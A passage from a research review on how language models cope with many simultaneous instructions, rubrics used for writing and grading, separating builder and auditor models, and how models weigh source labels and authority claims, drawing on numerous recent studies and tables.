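| Per-rule compliance (p) | 10 rules | 80 rules | 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 92% | 85% |
| 99% | 90% | 45% | 20% |
| 95% | 60% | 2% | 0.03% |

If the failures cluster in a few responses, the perfect-response rate is higher than the formula gives, up to p. If keeping one rule tends to break another, the rate can be lower.

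Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, gave ten models writing tasks with one to ten rules, such as required words or a set number of bullet points. The rules in each task were compatible, and a program checked whether each was followed. As the number of rules rose from one to ten, GPT-4o's per-rule compliance fell from 94% to 85%, while the share of its responses that followed every rule fell from 94% to 21%. That is close to the 20% expected if the model follows each rule independently 85% of the time (0.85 to the tenth power). If per-rule compliance had stayed at 94%, the same calculation would give 54%. So about 40 of the 73 points lost come from having more rules to follow, and the other 33 from the model following each rule less reliably.

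A regression that used only the number of rules predicted the perfect-response rate with an error of about 10%, even for combinations it hadn't been fitted on, probably because the rules always came from the same pool of 15. Harada and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as a judge model. It passed 66% of the ten-rule responses, while the program passed only 21%, so anyone relying on a judge model to count broken rules may not notice the decline.

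### Keywords by the hundred

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark named IFScale. Each model is asked to write a business report that includes 10 to 500 specified words, and a program counts how many appear. The best of the 20 models tested included only 68% of the words when there were 500.

Per-rule compliance declined in three ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, both reasoning models, were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then got worse and less consistent. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined steadily. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout dropped quickly and then levelled off, and models of this kind ended up including 7% to 15% of the words. In most failures the model left the word out entirely, though sometimes it wrote a variant, such as "accountable" for "accountability".

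These limits are already out of date. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026), by Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI agents, repeats the test on newer models. The newer models reached 100% at 500 words, so Arize extended the vocabulary to 10,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro began omitting words at around 750.

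At the highest constraint counts, the newer models also failed in new ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output budget on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote, reasonably, that a coherent report couldn't contain so many required terms.

Arize concludes that developers can now put thousands of instructions in one prompt. Its result supports this less strongly than it appears to, because a model that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still misses about 50. Those omissions hardly matter in a list of keywords, but 50 broken requirements in a contract would be a serious problem. Including a word is also one of the easiest instructions to follow, as Arize partly acknowledges by calling the test a proxy.

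### Harder rules

GPT-5.5 does far worse when the rules are varied and difficult. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models on prompts with 1 to 12 rules drawn from 36 types. One prompt asks for a short essay about renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". A checker removed combinations it found impossible to satisfy.

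GPT-5.5 did best, and its perfect-response rate fell below 50% at seven rules. Claude Opus 4.7 reached that point at six, Gemini 3.1 Pro at four, and the other twelve models at three or fewer. Many of these rules are hard to follow even alone, since the models together passed only about 71% of single-rule prompts.

Compliance also fell faster for some types of rule than for others. With each added rule, structural rules, such as an exact number of paragraphs, lost about twice as much of their original compliance as rules about words. Models often came close to a target, such as writing 48 words instead of 50, so the error was evidently in carrying out the rule and not in interpreting it.

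Vasileva also tested the independence assumption directly. For each pair of rule types, she measured how strongly their failures were correlated, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always occurring together). The average was 0.067. She concludes that failures are nearly independent and that the collapse comes from the accumulation of rules rather than from particular pairs that conflict.

The formula still can't be applied to her overall averages. With eight rules, the models kept 40.7% of the rules on average, which would imply a perfect-response rate of 0.08%. The measured rate was 5.7%, about 70 times as high. Averaging over unequal models explains at least part of the gap. If one model keeps 80% of its rules and another keeps none, their average compliance per rule is 40%. The first produces a perfect response 17% of the time and the second never does, so their average perfect-response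 rate is 8%.

Some models' failures also clustered. Over all prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 42% of individual rules and produced perfect responses 39% of the time, so when it failed, it usually broke most of the rules at once. It put its answer in the required tags only 47% of the time, which may partly explain this. The low average correlation describes the typical model in the test better than it describes this one.

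### From 10 rules to 160

A long system prompt or style guide can easily contain more than a dozen rules. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models on short essays with 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were the same every time: a range for the word count, an exact number of paragraphs, a required first word, a required closing sentence, and no exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words.

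The table shows the perfect-response rate, with each figure based on 160 responses. The last row shows the rate the formula would predict for Claude Sonnet 5 if its per-rule compliance stayed at 99.4%, the level implied by its ten-rule result.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
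| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| *Sonnet 5, predicted* | 93.8% | 88% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

At 80 rules, only four of the 800 responses were perfect. If each rule were followed at a constant rate, multiplying those rates together would predict far more perfect responses. The drop is more surprising because the average rule gets easier as rules are added. The harder structural rules make up half of the total at 10 rules but only 3% at 160.

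Eliav also found the same collapse by 80 rules when counting only the five fixed rules. Since the number of rules counted is constant, the models must have become much worse at keeping at least one of those five, plausibly the word count. Suppose the essay may have at most 200 words and half of the varied rules require a word. At 80 rules, the model has to fit in about 37 required words, or more than one word in every six. At 160 rules, it is more than one in every three. The rules don't contradict each other, but each required word leaves less room for the rest of the essay. Because every rule applies to the same short essay, the experiment can't separate this lack of room from a limit on how many rules a model can keep track of.

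The layout of the rules made little difference. Eliav wrote them as plain text, prose, a table, and Markdown. Markdown had no consistent advantage over plain text, and at 160 rules Qwen 35B's per-rule compliance was almost five points lower with Markdown. The main exception was Gemini Flash, whose compliance at 80 rules was 11 points lower with prose than with plain text and 15 points lower with a table. Many of those responses contained only a fragment of what looked like the model's own rule-checking instead of an essay.

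For most models, placement affected compliance more than layout did, but the direction of the effect varied. Moving the 160 rules from the system message to the user message raised per-rule compliance by 6.6 points in Claude Haiku and 5.1 in Qwen 35B. It lowered compliance by 8.7 points in Gemini Flash and 1.8 in Qwen 27B, and had no clear effect on Sonnet 5. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found a similar split between models when the two messages conflicted. Neither result supports a general rule about where to put constraints, so developers have to test the model they are using.

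### Rules that make each other harder

*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) gives an example of how following one rule can break several others. Anand and Chattaraj asked GPT-5-mini for advice with eight rules attached. It obeyed the rule to write valid JSON, but omitted the required short title, "Assumptions" heading and final "Summary:" line because JSON has no place for them. It also broke a rule to write only in lowercase. Anand and Chattaraj also attribute this to the JSON, but JSON can be entirely lowercase, so that failure was avoidable.

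They then tested all 231 pairs from a pool of 22 rules. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible, such as at most 50 words and at least 150. Of the remaining 216, about 12% failed significantly more often than the two rules' separate failure rates would predict, though the share depends on the statistical test. One such pair combined exactly five bullet points with a section on assumptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never followed both rules together, although a writer could easily do so.

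As the number of rules rose to 20, per-rule compliance fell from about 96% to 60% for Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. Part of this decline was inevitable because the rules were drawn at random from a pool of 22 that included 15 pairs impossible to satisfy together. A set of 20 contains any given pair 82% of the time, so on average about 12 of the impossible pairs were present, and no model could have kept every rule.

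Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, use the term "soft conflict" for two rules that are difficult but not impossible to follow together, such as writing at least 300 words without repeating any. To measure soft conflict in a set of rules, they give a model two of the rules at a time and count the responses that break at least one. The score for the set is:

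conflict score = (sum of the counts over all ordered pairs) ÷ (number of rules)

The average score rose from 0.24 with two rules to 2.03 with ten. Elder and colleagues take this as a sign that growing conflict partly explains why compliance falls. But a set of k rules has k(k − 1) ordered pairs, so dividing by k leaves a score that grows with k − 1 even if the pairs are no harder. Dividing by k − 1 as well gives the average for a single pair:

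| Rules in the set | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published conflict score | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 1.59 | 2.03 |
| Average per pair | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The typical pair of rules was as hard in a set of ten as in a set of two, but the number of other rules each rule could clash with grew from one to nine. That growth is a real drawback of adding rules. However, the score also includes failures unrelated to conflict, because a rule that is hard on its own raises the count for every pair it belongs to.

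In another case, from Harada and colleagues' coding tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines to 79 characters in 97% of its programs when that was the only style rule, but in only 2% when there were five others. One of the five required a licence notice, which a model could easily write in long lines. If that is the reason, most of the drop came from that one rule rather than from the number of rules.

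### Measuring the number of rules alone

Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, cites this line-length result as a reason not to measure load by the number of rules. When rules share one text, each new rule also changes the task. He therefore designed rules that can't interfere with each other. The model must rewrite a meaningless string of nouns using a list of replacement rules, such as changing every "lake" to "stone". No word appears in more than one rule, so following one rule never affects what another requires. A program compares the output with the correct word at each position and marks each replacement right or wrong.

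Instruction capacity is the number of rules at which the share of correct replacements falls to a chosen level. Kutomanov calculates it as follows:

1. Run the task with different numbers of rules, lengths of text and proportions of words to replace.
2. Fit a model in which each kind of load lowers the log-odds of a correct replacement, ln(π / (1 − π)), where π is the probability that the replacement is correct.
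3. Set the other loads to their easiest values, then find the number of rules at which the average share of correct replacements is 95%.

He demonstrated the method on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, with 2,958 requests and 642,430 replacements. Its capacity was about 37 to 38 rules, but only 18 to 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. Having to replace a higher proportion of the words lowered accuracy even with few rules. With eight rules, the model got about half the replacements right when the text had only eight different words, and nearly all of them when it had 64.

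Because these rules can't interfere with each other, the decline shows that increasing the number of rules is enough to make them harder to follow, at least for this model. The 95% refers to individual replacements, so it doesn't mean that the model could reliably keep 37 rules at once. If each rule applied to one word and failures were independent, the model would get all 37 replacements right about 15% of the time.

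Kutomanov hopes to use capacity as a common scale for measuring the load of ordinary prompts. That would require a conversion rate between word replacements and real constraints. GPT-5.5's results suggest this rate will be hard to find, because the model handled thousands of keywords but struggled with seven harder rules.

### Which rules get lost

In these experiments, whether the model dropped a rule depended more on the kind of rule, and sometimes on its place in the list, than on its importance.

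In IFScale, position had little effect in short lists. With 150 to 200 keywords, models missed those in the last third of the list noticeably more often than those in the first third, and beyond 300 the errors spread out more evenly. Vasileva shuffled her rules and found that position had almost no effect with up to 12 rules. In earlier work that Kutomanov summarises, GPT-4 favoured the first words in a list, while Llama 3 8B favoured the last. Putting the most important rules first is therefore an easy precaution for a long list, but it won't help with every model.

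Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, tested how well three models followed different kinds of rules when given an extra task. For example, a prompt asking for an essay that ends with a certain phrase might also include a question or an arithmetic problem. Overall compliance fell by up to about 20 points. Compliance with prohibitions, such as a ban on certain words, hardly fell, while compliance with rules about the end of the response fell most. Adding one arithmetic problem reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance with a required final phrase by 50 points.

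Mittal compares this to prospective memory, the psychological term for remembering to do something later. A model can apply a ban on commas at every word, but it has to remember a required ending while writing hundreds of words about something else. This is consistent with Vasileva's finding that compliance declines fastest for rules requiring continuous tracking, because a ban doesn't depend on what the model has already written, whereas a word count requires a running total.

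The 50-point drop comes from only six prompts, and some of it may reflect ambiguous instructions. If the user asks for an essay that ends with a given phrase and then adds an arithmetic problem, a model could reasonably put the phrase at the end of the essay and solve the problem afterwards. Mittal's checker would count that as a failure.

Mittal also tried putting the rule under an "important" heading and adding a reminder at the end of the prompt, and compliance rose to between 90% and 100%. But these prompts also left out the original essay, so part of the rise may be due to the easier task. With several rules at once, the effect of the reminder ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20. Each comparison used few prompts, so the range may be mostly noise, but it gives no reason to rely on a general reminder for a long list of constraints.

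### The cost to the task itself

Rules about form can make the content worse. In Mittal's paper, adding a formatting rule lowered o4-mini's accuracy on single arithmetic problems from 93% to 86%, and the other two models lost 3 and 11 points. The paper's most striking figure, a drop from 93% to 27%, compares accuracy on single problems without the rule to accuracy on sets of three with it.

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*. They took problems that a model had already solved and derived five constraints from each correct answer, covering its method, length, style, keywords and structure. They then gave the model the same problems with those constraints attached. Since each earlier answer satisfied all five, the model was capable of solving the problem within them.

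Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 91% of these problems, averaged over mathematics, questions that require several facts, and programming. GPT-4.1 mini kept 94% of its successes in mathematics but only 51% in programming. Some models reasoned incorrectly, while others found the right solution but left out something the task required. The first few constraints caused most of the decline, and adding more made little difference.

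A model might also fail a problem the second time for reasons unrelated to the constraints. Qi and colleagues partly controlled for this by rewording some of the mathematics problems to be as long as the constrained versions. Six models solved 93% to 98% of the reworded problems, and their scores were 3 to 8 percentage points lower with the constraints. So the effect in mathematics is real but modest. The control didn't cover programming, but the losses there are too large for rewording to be a likely explanation.

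### Standing rules in a package

Calboreanu's file of standing preferences goes into every package, so each line adds a rule even when it is irrelevant to the task. If the customer's proposal has 20 requirements and the model meets each one 99% of the time, it will meet all of them in 82% of drafts. If the employee's company adds a file of 30 preferences that the model meets equally reliably, it will meet all 50 rules in only 61% of drafts, even if the preferences don't make the customer's requirements harder to meet.

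The priority ordering doesn't solve this problem, because the 50 rules don't conflict and all of them still apply. None of these experiments included instructions about which rules to drop if the model couldn't follow them all, so it is unknown whether a ranking would keep the model from dropping the customer's 20. Based on Mittal's evidence, a model writing a long draft would probably follow a ban on naming clients more often than a requirement to include a closing statement, even if the requirement ranked higher.

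The employee can give the model fewer preferences to follow by leaving out those that don't apply to a proposal and using ordinary software for the mechanical ones. For instance, after the model has finished, a short script can add the version number and date that Calboreanu requires.

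## Rubrics as guides for writing and as tests of the result

A rubric usually gives each criterion a weight, so it can show how much missing a rule would lower the score. A user can give the rubric to the model that writes, to the model that judges the result, or to both.

### Weights and ranks

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, define a rubric as a set of N criteria, each with a weight:

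rubric = {(c₁, w₁), (c₂, w₂), …, (cₙ, wₙ)}, with n = N

A grader marks each criterion cᵢ as met (bᵢ = 1) or not met (bᵢ = 0). The score is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight:

score = Σ wᵢbᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

A program can check some criteria, such as a word count. Others, such as tone or depth of reasoning, need a judge model.

Suppose the customer asks in its requirements when the new system will be in use, and a model drafts two answers. Answer A is "Priya Shah will lead the project. Her team will copy your records across in weekly batches and train your staff before the old system closes." Answer B is "The new system will be in use by 30 June."

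| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the date when the system will be in use | 5 | No | Yes |
| Names the project leader | 3 | Yes | No |
| Explains how the old records will move | 2 | Yes | No |
| Mentions staff training | 2 | Yes | No |
| Has at most 30 words | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Score | | 8/13 = 62% | 6/13 = 46% |

Answer A wins without answering the question because the other criteria together outweigh the date, even though the date has the largest weight. A strict ranking would compare the answers on the date first and choose B. The problem gets worse as rubrics get longer. Li and colleagues' rubrics for writing and medical requests average more than 30 criteria, and if 30 criteria had equal weights, each would be worth about 3% of the score.

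Labels offer a middle way, as in *MetaRubric* (2026), where a model labels each criterion as a must-have, a should-have, a nice-to-have or a contraindication (something the response should avoid). Someone still has to decide how a missing must-have affects the score. If the omission disqualifies the answer, B wins, and the weights matter only when comparing answers that give a date.

### Writing with the rubric in view

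*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of writing on a benchmark of 1,000 requests. A model answered directly, revised its draft after commenting on it in general terms, or scored its draft against a list of criteria and revised it until the draft reached 90% or the model ran out of rounds. Other models had written the criteria from the request alone.

Across six models, revision guided by criteria did best on most measures, and general comments helped less reliably. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.80 out of 1 when it answered directly, 0.82 with criteria prepared by people, and 0.86 with criteria from another model, Kimi-K2. The 0.80 score comes from a separate part of the paper, so the gains are approximate.

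The benchmark's own critic model gave these scores, so the gain is more than a higher mark on the list that guided the revision. But the scores still come from a single model, whose judgments match human preferences 84% of the time. The improvement was also uneven. In a later version of the paper, criteria from a small model trained to write them raised DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's overall score from 0.80 to 0.86, while its score on length requirements fell from 0.83 to 0.82. A proposal revised this way could be better written but no closer to 15 pages.

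The stopping rule allows this. In the example above, an answer that met every criterion except the 30-word limit would score 12/13, or 92%, and revision would stop. The weights in *Writer-R1* can also be accidental, because each criterion's scale has two points per level. A criterion with eight levels is worth up to 16 points and one with five levels only 10, regardless of which matters more.

Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, tested more directly whether meeting one list of criteria improves an answer by another standard. They used 105 questions from HealthBench, a set of health questions with marking criteria written by physicians:

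1. GPT-5.6 Terra answers a question.
2. Another model writes a rubric after seeing only the question.
3. GPT-5.6 Terra edits its answer as little as possible so that it meets every criterion in that rubric.
4. A judge model scores the old and new answers on the physicians' rubric.

The measure of success is the net number of physicians' criteria gained, divided by the number the first answer missed. It was 11% with rubrics from Claude Opus 5, but with rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, any gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Someone who checked only the generated rubric would have found that the revised answer met every item.

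Skalnes and colleagues also edited answers to fail every generated criterion, and the edited answers then failed 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had previously met. A generated rubric therefore seems much more useful for detecting a bad draft than for improving a decent one. The same pattern appeared when they changed one criterion at a time, which suggests that it isn't simply the result of ruining the whole answer. Fixing a missed criterion had no effect on the physicians' score in 82% to 87% of cases, compared with 47% to 57% for breaking a met one.

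The physicians' rubric is an imperfect measure of quality. It scored physicians' own answers above deliberately poor ones only about 60% of the time, which casts doubt on the rubric, the answers or both. The edits tested in the experiment were also small, and a model that saw the rubric before writing might gain more.

A rubric can also improve later answers written without it. Bablani, Gupta and Chen (2026), in *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, started with two copies of a small model, which they call the teacher and the student. The student answers a health question without seeing the rubric. The teacher has the rubric in its prompt and computes, at each point in the student's answer, how likely it would be to write each possible next token. Training then reduces the average over all tokens of

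D(student given question and answer so far, teacher given question, rubric and answer so far)

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The table shows scores on 2,500 new questions, which the student answered without a rubric. For the two methods with a teacher, it gives the best of four versions.

| Model | Before training | Teacher sees the rubric | Teacher sees a model answer | Rubric score used as a reward |
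|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.169 | 0.215 | 0.172 | 0.193 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.269 | 0.347 | 0.274 | 0.268 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.141 | 0.213 | 0.134 | 0.116 |

Each new question had its own rubric, so the student must have learned something more general than one rubric's criteria. It may have learned what physicians value, or only habits that this kind of rubric rewards, such as asking for more context. Results on the hardest questions suggest that it learned some of both. Accuracy rose in the two larger models, but in Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 0.043 to 0.038 even though the combined score rose from 0.503 to 0.542. When Bablani and colleagues instead used the rubric score as a reward, that model's combined score also rose, but its accuracy fell to 0.008.

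One of their measurements is relevant to ranking Rubric below Exemplar. Before any training, they compared how much a rubric and an example answer each shifted Qwen2.5-7B's next-token probabilities. The rubric shifted them 1.7 times as much as the example on the model's own drafts, but the example shifted them about five times as much as the rubric on the example's own text. An example evidently draws the model towards one text, while a rubric influences many possible drafts. The two documents didn't conflict, so the result doesn't show which one the model would follow if they did, but a Rubric may affect a draft more than its fourth place suggests.

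### Judging with the rubric

A judge model agrees more closely with human graders when it is given the rubric they use. Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, had four models mark 1,200 answers from a university exam on Linux commands, with and without the teachers' rubric. Three teachers had already marked every answer. The study measured agreement as an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect, and error as the average difference from the teachers' mark on questions worth 0.25 to 1.25 points.

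| Model | Agreement without rubric | Agreement with rubric | Error without rubric | Error with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.829 | 0.888 | 0.144 | 0.100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.809 | 0.863 | 0.165 | 0.124 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.779 | 0.847 | 0.184 | 0.132 |
| GLM 5 | 0.793 | 0.844 | 0.170 | 0.126 |

The rubric improved every model's score by more than 0.044, the gap between the best and worst models when both used it. The teachers still agreed with each other far better, at 0.949 on a stricter version of the measure, with an average error of 0.028.

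The rubric may not account for all of the gain. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues say the rubric version also adds a correct answer, although the prompts they print include one in both versions. The teachers had also marked with this rubric, so a model that reads it learns how these teachers mark, which isn't the same as marking better. A company preparing a bid, though, audits it mainly to predict the customer's marks.

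Judge models don't always follow the priorities in a rubric. According to *RubricBench* (2026), they made systematic errors even with human-written rubrics, and tended to weight criteria differently than the rubric's author intended. They also had trouble when the right response was to decline or to ask a question. In one case, the human rubric rewarded recognising that information was missing, but a model's rubric required a numerical result, so the judge accepted a response based on invented assumptions. *RubricBench* suggests marking criteria as hard or soft, or stating their weights, so the judge doesn't have to infer which ones are binding.

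Another way to keep minor criteria from outweighing a major one is to give credit only when a response meets every criterion. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li et al., 2025) applies this rule to 1,645 prompts. Experts wrote the prompts and up to 20 criteria for each, and OpenAI's o3-mini judged each criterion separately. GPT-5 had the highest average, 77.9%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 74.7%, though newer models have since replaced both. The prompts are harder than ordinary ones because the researchers kept only those on which a model had failed.

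GPT-5 passed 86.9% of the single-message prompts, which have 7.4 criteria on average. If its failures were independent, it met about 98% of individual criteria. At that level, mistakes by the judge, o3-mini, matter a good deal. If the judge wrongly failed 2% of the criteria a response had met, even a flawless model would score only about 86%.

Under this rule, both answers about the new system fail. A response that omits the date gets the same zero as one that gives the date, names the leader, covers records and training, and runs to 31 words. Requiring every criterion ensures that no response passes without meeting the most important one, but it doesn't help in choosing between imperfect drafts.

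### Keeping the builder and the auditor apart

Calboreanu's workflow has an Auditor stage after the Builder stage. Such a division applies the rule that whoever builds the output must not audit it, much as a company doesn't let the same person approve and pay its invoices.

A model that checks its own draft tends to repeat its own misreadings. If it took 15 pages as a maximum when writing, it will probably do the same when checking. If it checks in the same conversation, the draft and the arguments for it are also still in the context, and Huang and colleagues found that earlier replies can carry over into later ones. A new conversation with the same model removes the old arguments but may leave the misreading. A different model may read the requirement correctly, and a program that counts pages only needs someone to set the right number.

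Builders can still check their own work under this rule. The models in *Writer-R1* improved their drafts by scoring and revising them. But the builder's final score is weak evidence that the draft is acceptable, because the builder has been revising to raise that score.

Separation also does little when the rubric both sides use is missing a criterion. In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score an answer on one criterion, suggest a change and rewrite the answer. GPT-5 judged the rewrites on the same criterion that had guided them, and found that 73% of answers improved and about 7% got worse. GPT-5 had also written the rubrics and rewrites used for training. If it overlooks some kind of mistake, that mistake will be missing from the rubrics and will go uncorrected in the rewrites and uncounted in the final check.

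Du and colleagues kept a training example only if Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the answer the same score as GPT-5. This guards against eccentric scores, but the other two models were applying GPT-5's criteria, so their agreement couldn't show that a criterion was missing.

The same thing can happen with the proposal. Suppose the customer requires prices without tax, but the company's rubric requires only that the proposal state its prices. The builder includes tax, and the auditor passes the draft because it states prices. To catch this, the auditor needs the customer's requirements as well as the rubric, and it should list what the customer demands before reading the rubric or the draft. *MetaRubric*'s instructions similarly forbid using candidate responses to define the requirements. Li and colleagues do show their models a sample response, because criteria written from a request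 alone tend to be generic, but they then merge lists from several models to reduce the bias of any one. An auditor could also merge lists from several models, without showing them a sample response.

### When Rubric and Authority disagree

Under Calboreanu's ranking, a Rubric that specifies a single-column layout overrides a prompt that specifies two columns, but an Authority that specifies two columns overrides the Rubric.

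The experiments above don't show whether a model would follow that order. Their criteria describe a good answer to the same question, so the experiments don't measure what happens when a visible rubric contradicts an instruction. *AdvancedIF* tries to prevent such contradictions by having the same person write the prompt and its criteria.

A revision loop can let a lower-ranked document override a higher-ranked one, even if the builder follows the ranking. Suppose the customer requires 15 pages, but the company's rubric, which ranks fourth, comes from an older bid and rewards proposals of at most 10. The builder follows the ranking and writes 15 pages. The auditor has only the rubric, marks the length as a failure and returns the draft. If the loop continues until the auditor is satisfied, the builder will eventually cut the proposal to 10 pages. The auditor therefore also needs the priority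 ordering and the top-ranked document.

How to resolve the disagreement depends on who wrote the rubric. If the company wrote it to check the draft against the requirements, the rubric has no authority of its own, and the 10-page criterion is an error that someone should correct before either model sees it. If the customer published it as the scoring scheme for the bids, it is as good a guide to the customer's wishes as the requirements, so it belongs under Authority, and the company should ask the customer which figure is right. Without a reply, 15 pages is the safer choice if the customer may reject a bid without scoring it because it breaks a mandatory requirement.

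The same reasoning suggests a general way to combine the two roles, in which the Authority supplies conditions that every draft must meet and the Rubric's weights are used to choose among the drafts that do. Answer A would then fail for lack of a date, however well it scored on everything else. The list of conditions should be short, since a judge model's mistakes compound as the list grows. A program should check as many of the conditions as possible.

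## Metadata and whether models use it

A context package can contain two documents that disagree about a fact, and ranking their roles doesn't show which is right. Suppose the company's capability statement puts the number of engineers at 40 and a newspaper profile puts it at 25. A person would ask who wrote each document and when. Such conflicts are common in material that software collects automatically. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker et al., 2026) cites an earlier finding that searches return contradictory evidence for a quarter of general-knowledge questions, even unambiguous ones.

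### Kinds of metadata

Apart from the typed prompt, whose low rank Calboreanu calls the Metadata Paradox, his Metadata role covers facts that do quite different work:

- **Facts about the task**, such as its deadline or audience, shape the output. They seldom bear on what is true, although the date a question concerns can determine which of two documents applies.
- **Facts about a source**, such as its author, date and publisher, are evidence about whether to believe it.
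- **Computed labels**, such as confidence scores and identifiers, come from software that has processed the document, and are only as good as that software.

To find out whether a model uses any of these, researchers change the metadata, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the answer changes.

### Which sources models prefer

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, did this for source names. They took fictional people, buildings and companies and changed one detail of each, such as a date of birth, to an equally plausible value. This gave them 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables, which no model could resolve from memory. They attributed each table to an invented source and asked a multiple-choice question about the detail. For each pair they measured

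source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables alone)

where P(A) is the probability that the model picks the answer in table A. They also ran every pair in both orders, because models tend to favour one position.

Overall, the models preferred government agencies, then newspapers, with named people and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 open models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, but a person's age or academic title mattered little.

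Repetition reversed this preference. When the prompt contained the social media user's table twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's, even though both copies came from the same user. When the prompt attributed a single copy to two users, the models still favoured the government's table. They were evidently responding to repeated text rather than the number of sources. An instruction to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preference. Fine-tuning one small model and adding a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition by 79%.

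The models had to answer without reasoning, and stronger models might do better. Still, three old bids in a package that repeat the figure of 25 engineers could outweigh one current document with the right number.

### Claims of authority

A preference for sources labelled official is only useful if the labels are accurate. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added a note to trivia questions, attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source". Seven of the eight models changed 45% to 88% of the answers they had otherwise got right. A user's claim to be an expert had less effect on most of the models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted both.

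Wording alone can give a claim authority. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), nine models adopted a wrong arithmetic result more readily from a tool than from a user. They also adopted it more readily when the user cited an unchecked calculator ("my calculator showed") than when the user wrote "I believe the answer is". In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026), models sharply discounted misleading suggestions attributed to a patient, but not those attributed to an authority or presented with a neutral attribution.

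Statistics can lend the same kind of authority. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace discussion in which one of four sources disagreed with the rest. Adding valid statistics to that source's description of its method increased the source's influence, and adding impossible ones produced about 74% of that increase. One impossible statistic was a margin of error far too narrow for a sample of 2,400. When the models reviewed that claim alone, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time.

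Pradhan and Goley conclude that telling models to check the numbers produces blanket scepticism. That fits Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose reliance on valid statistics fell about as much as its reliance on impossible ones, but it overstates the problem for Claude Opus 4.5. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the dissenting source), the instruction lowered Opus's score from 0.67 to 0.43 when the statistics were impossible, but only from 0.68 to 0.63 when they were valid.

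### Recognising the better source and acting on it

An earlier benchmark, *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), tested whether models could discard untrustworthy sources when the prompt told them to. It used documents about fictional subjects, written in the style of encyclopedias, newspapers, internet forums and fan fiction, and labelled each with a web address. The table shows how often four models used a detail from fan fiction or otherwise failed to give the right answer.

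| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question that only the fan fiction covers | 99.8% | 71.3% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| Answer a question on which *Britannica* contradicts it | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Write a summary from both documents | 29.5% | 6.7% | 33.5% | 48.7% |

OpenAI's two reasoning models, o4-mini and o3, nearly always chose the encyclopedia when the documents disagreed. They did much worse when nothing contradicted the fan fiction. This was also the case in the summaries, where each document contributed different facts. A source label thus seems to help a model choose between conflicting claims more than it helps the model reject a claim that nothing contradicts. Companies have since replaced all four models.

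Ahdritz and Kleiman also found that models could rate sources correctly without acting on the ratings. When two news articles gave different colours for a politician's shirt, Gemini sometimes answered that it didn't know, while explaining that the Reuters article was more trustworthy.

This gap persists in some current models. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources, one with a better record of accuracy than the other. They then swapped the two records and measured how far the model's choices moved:

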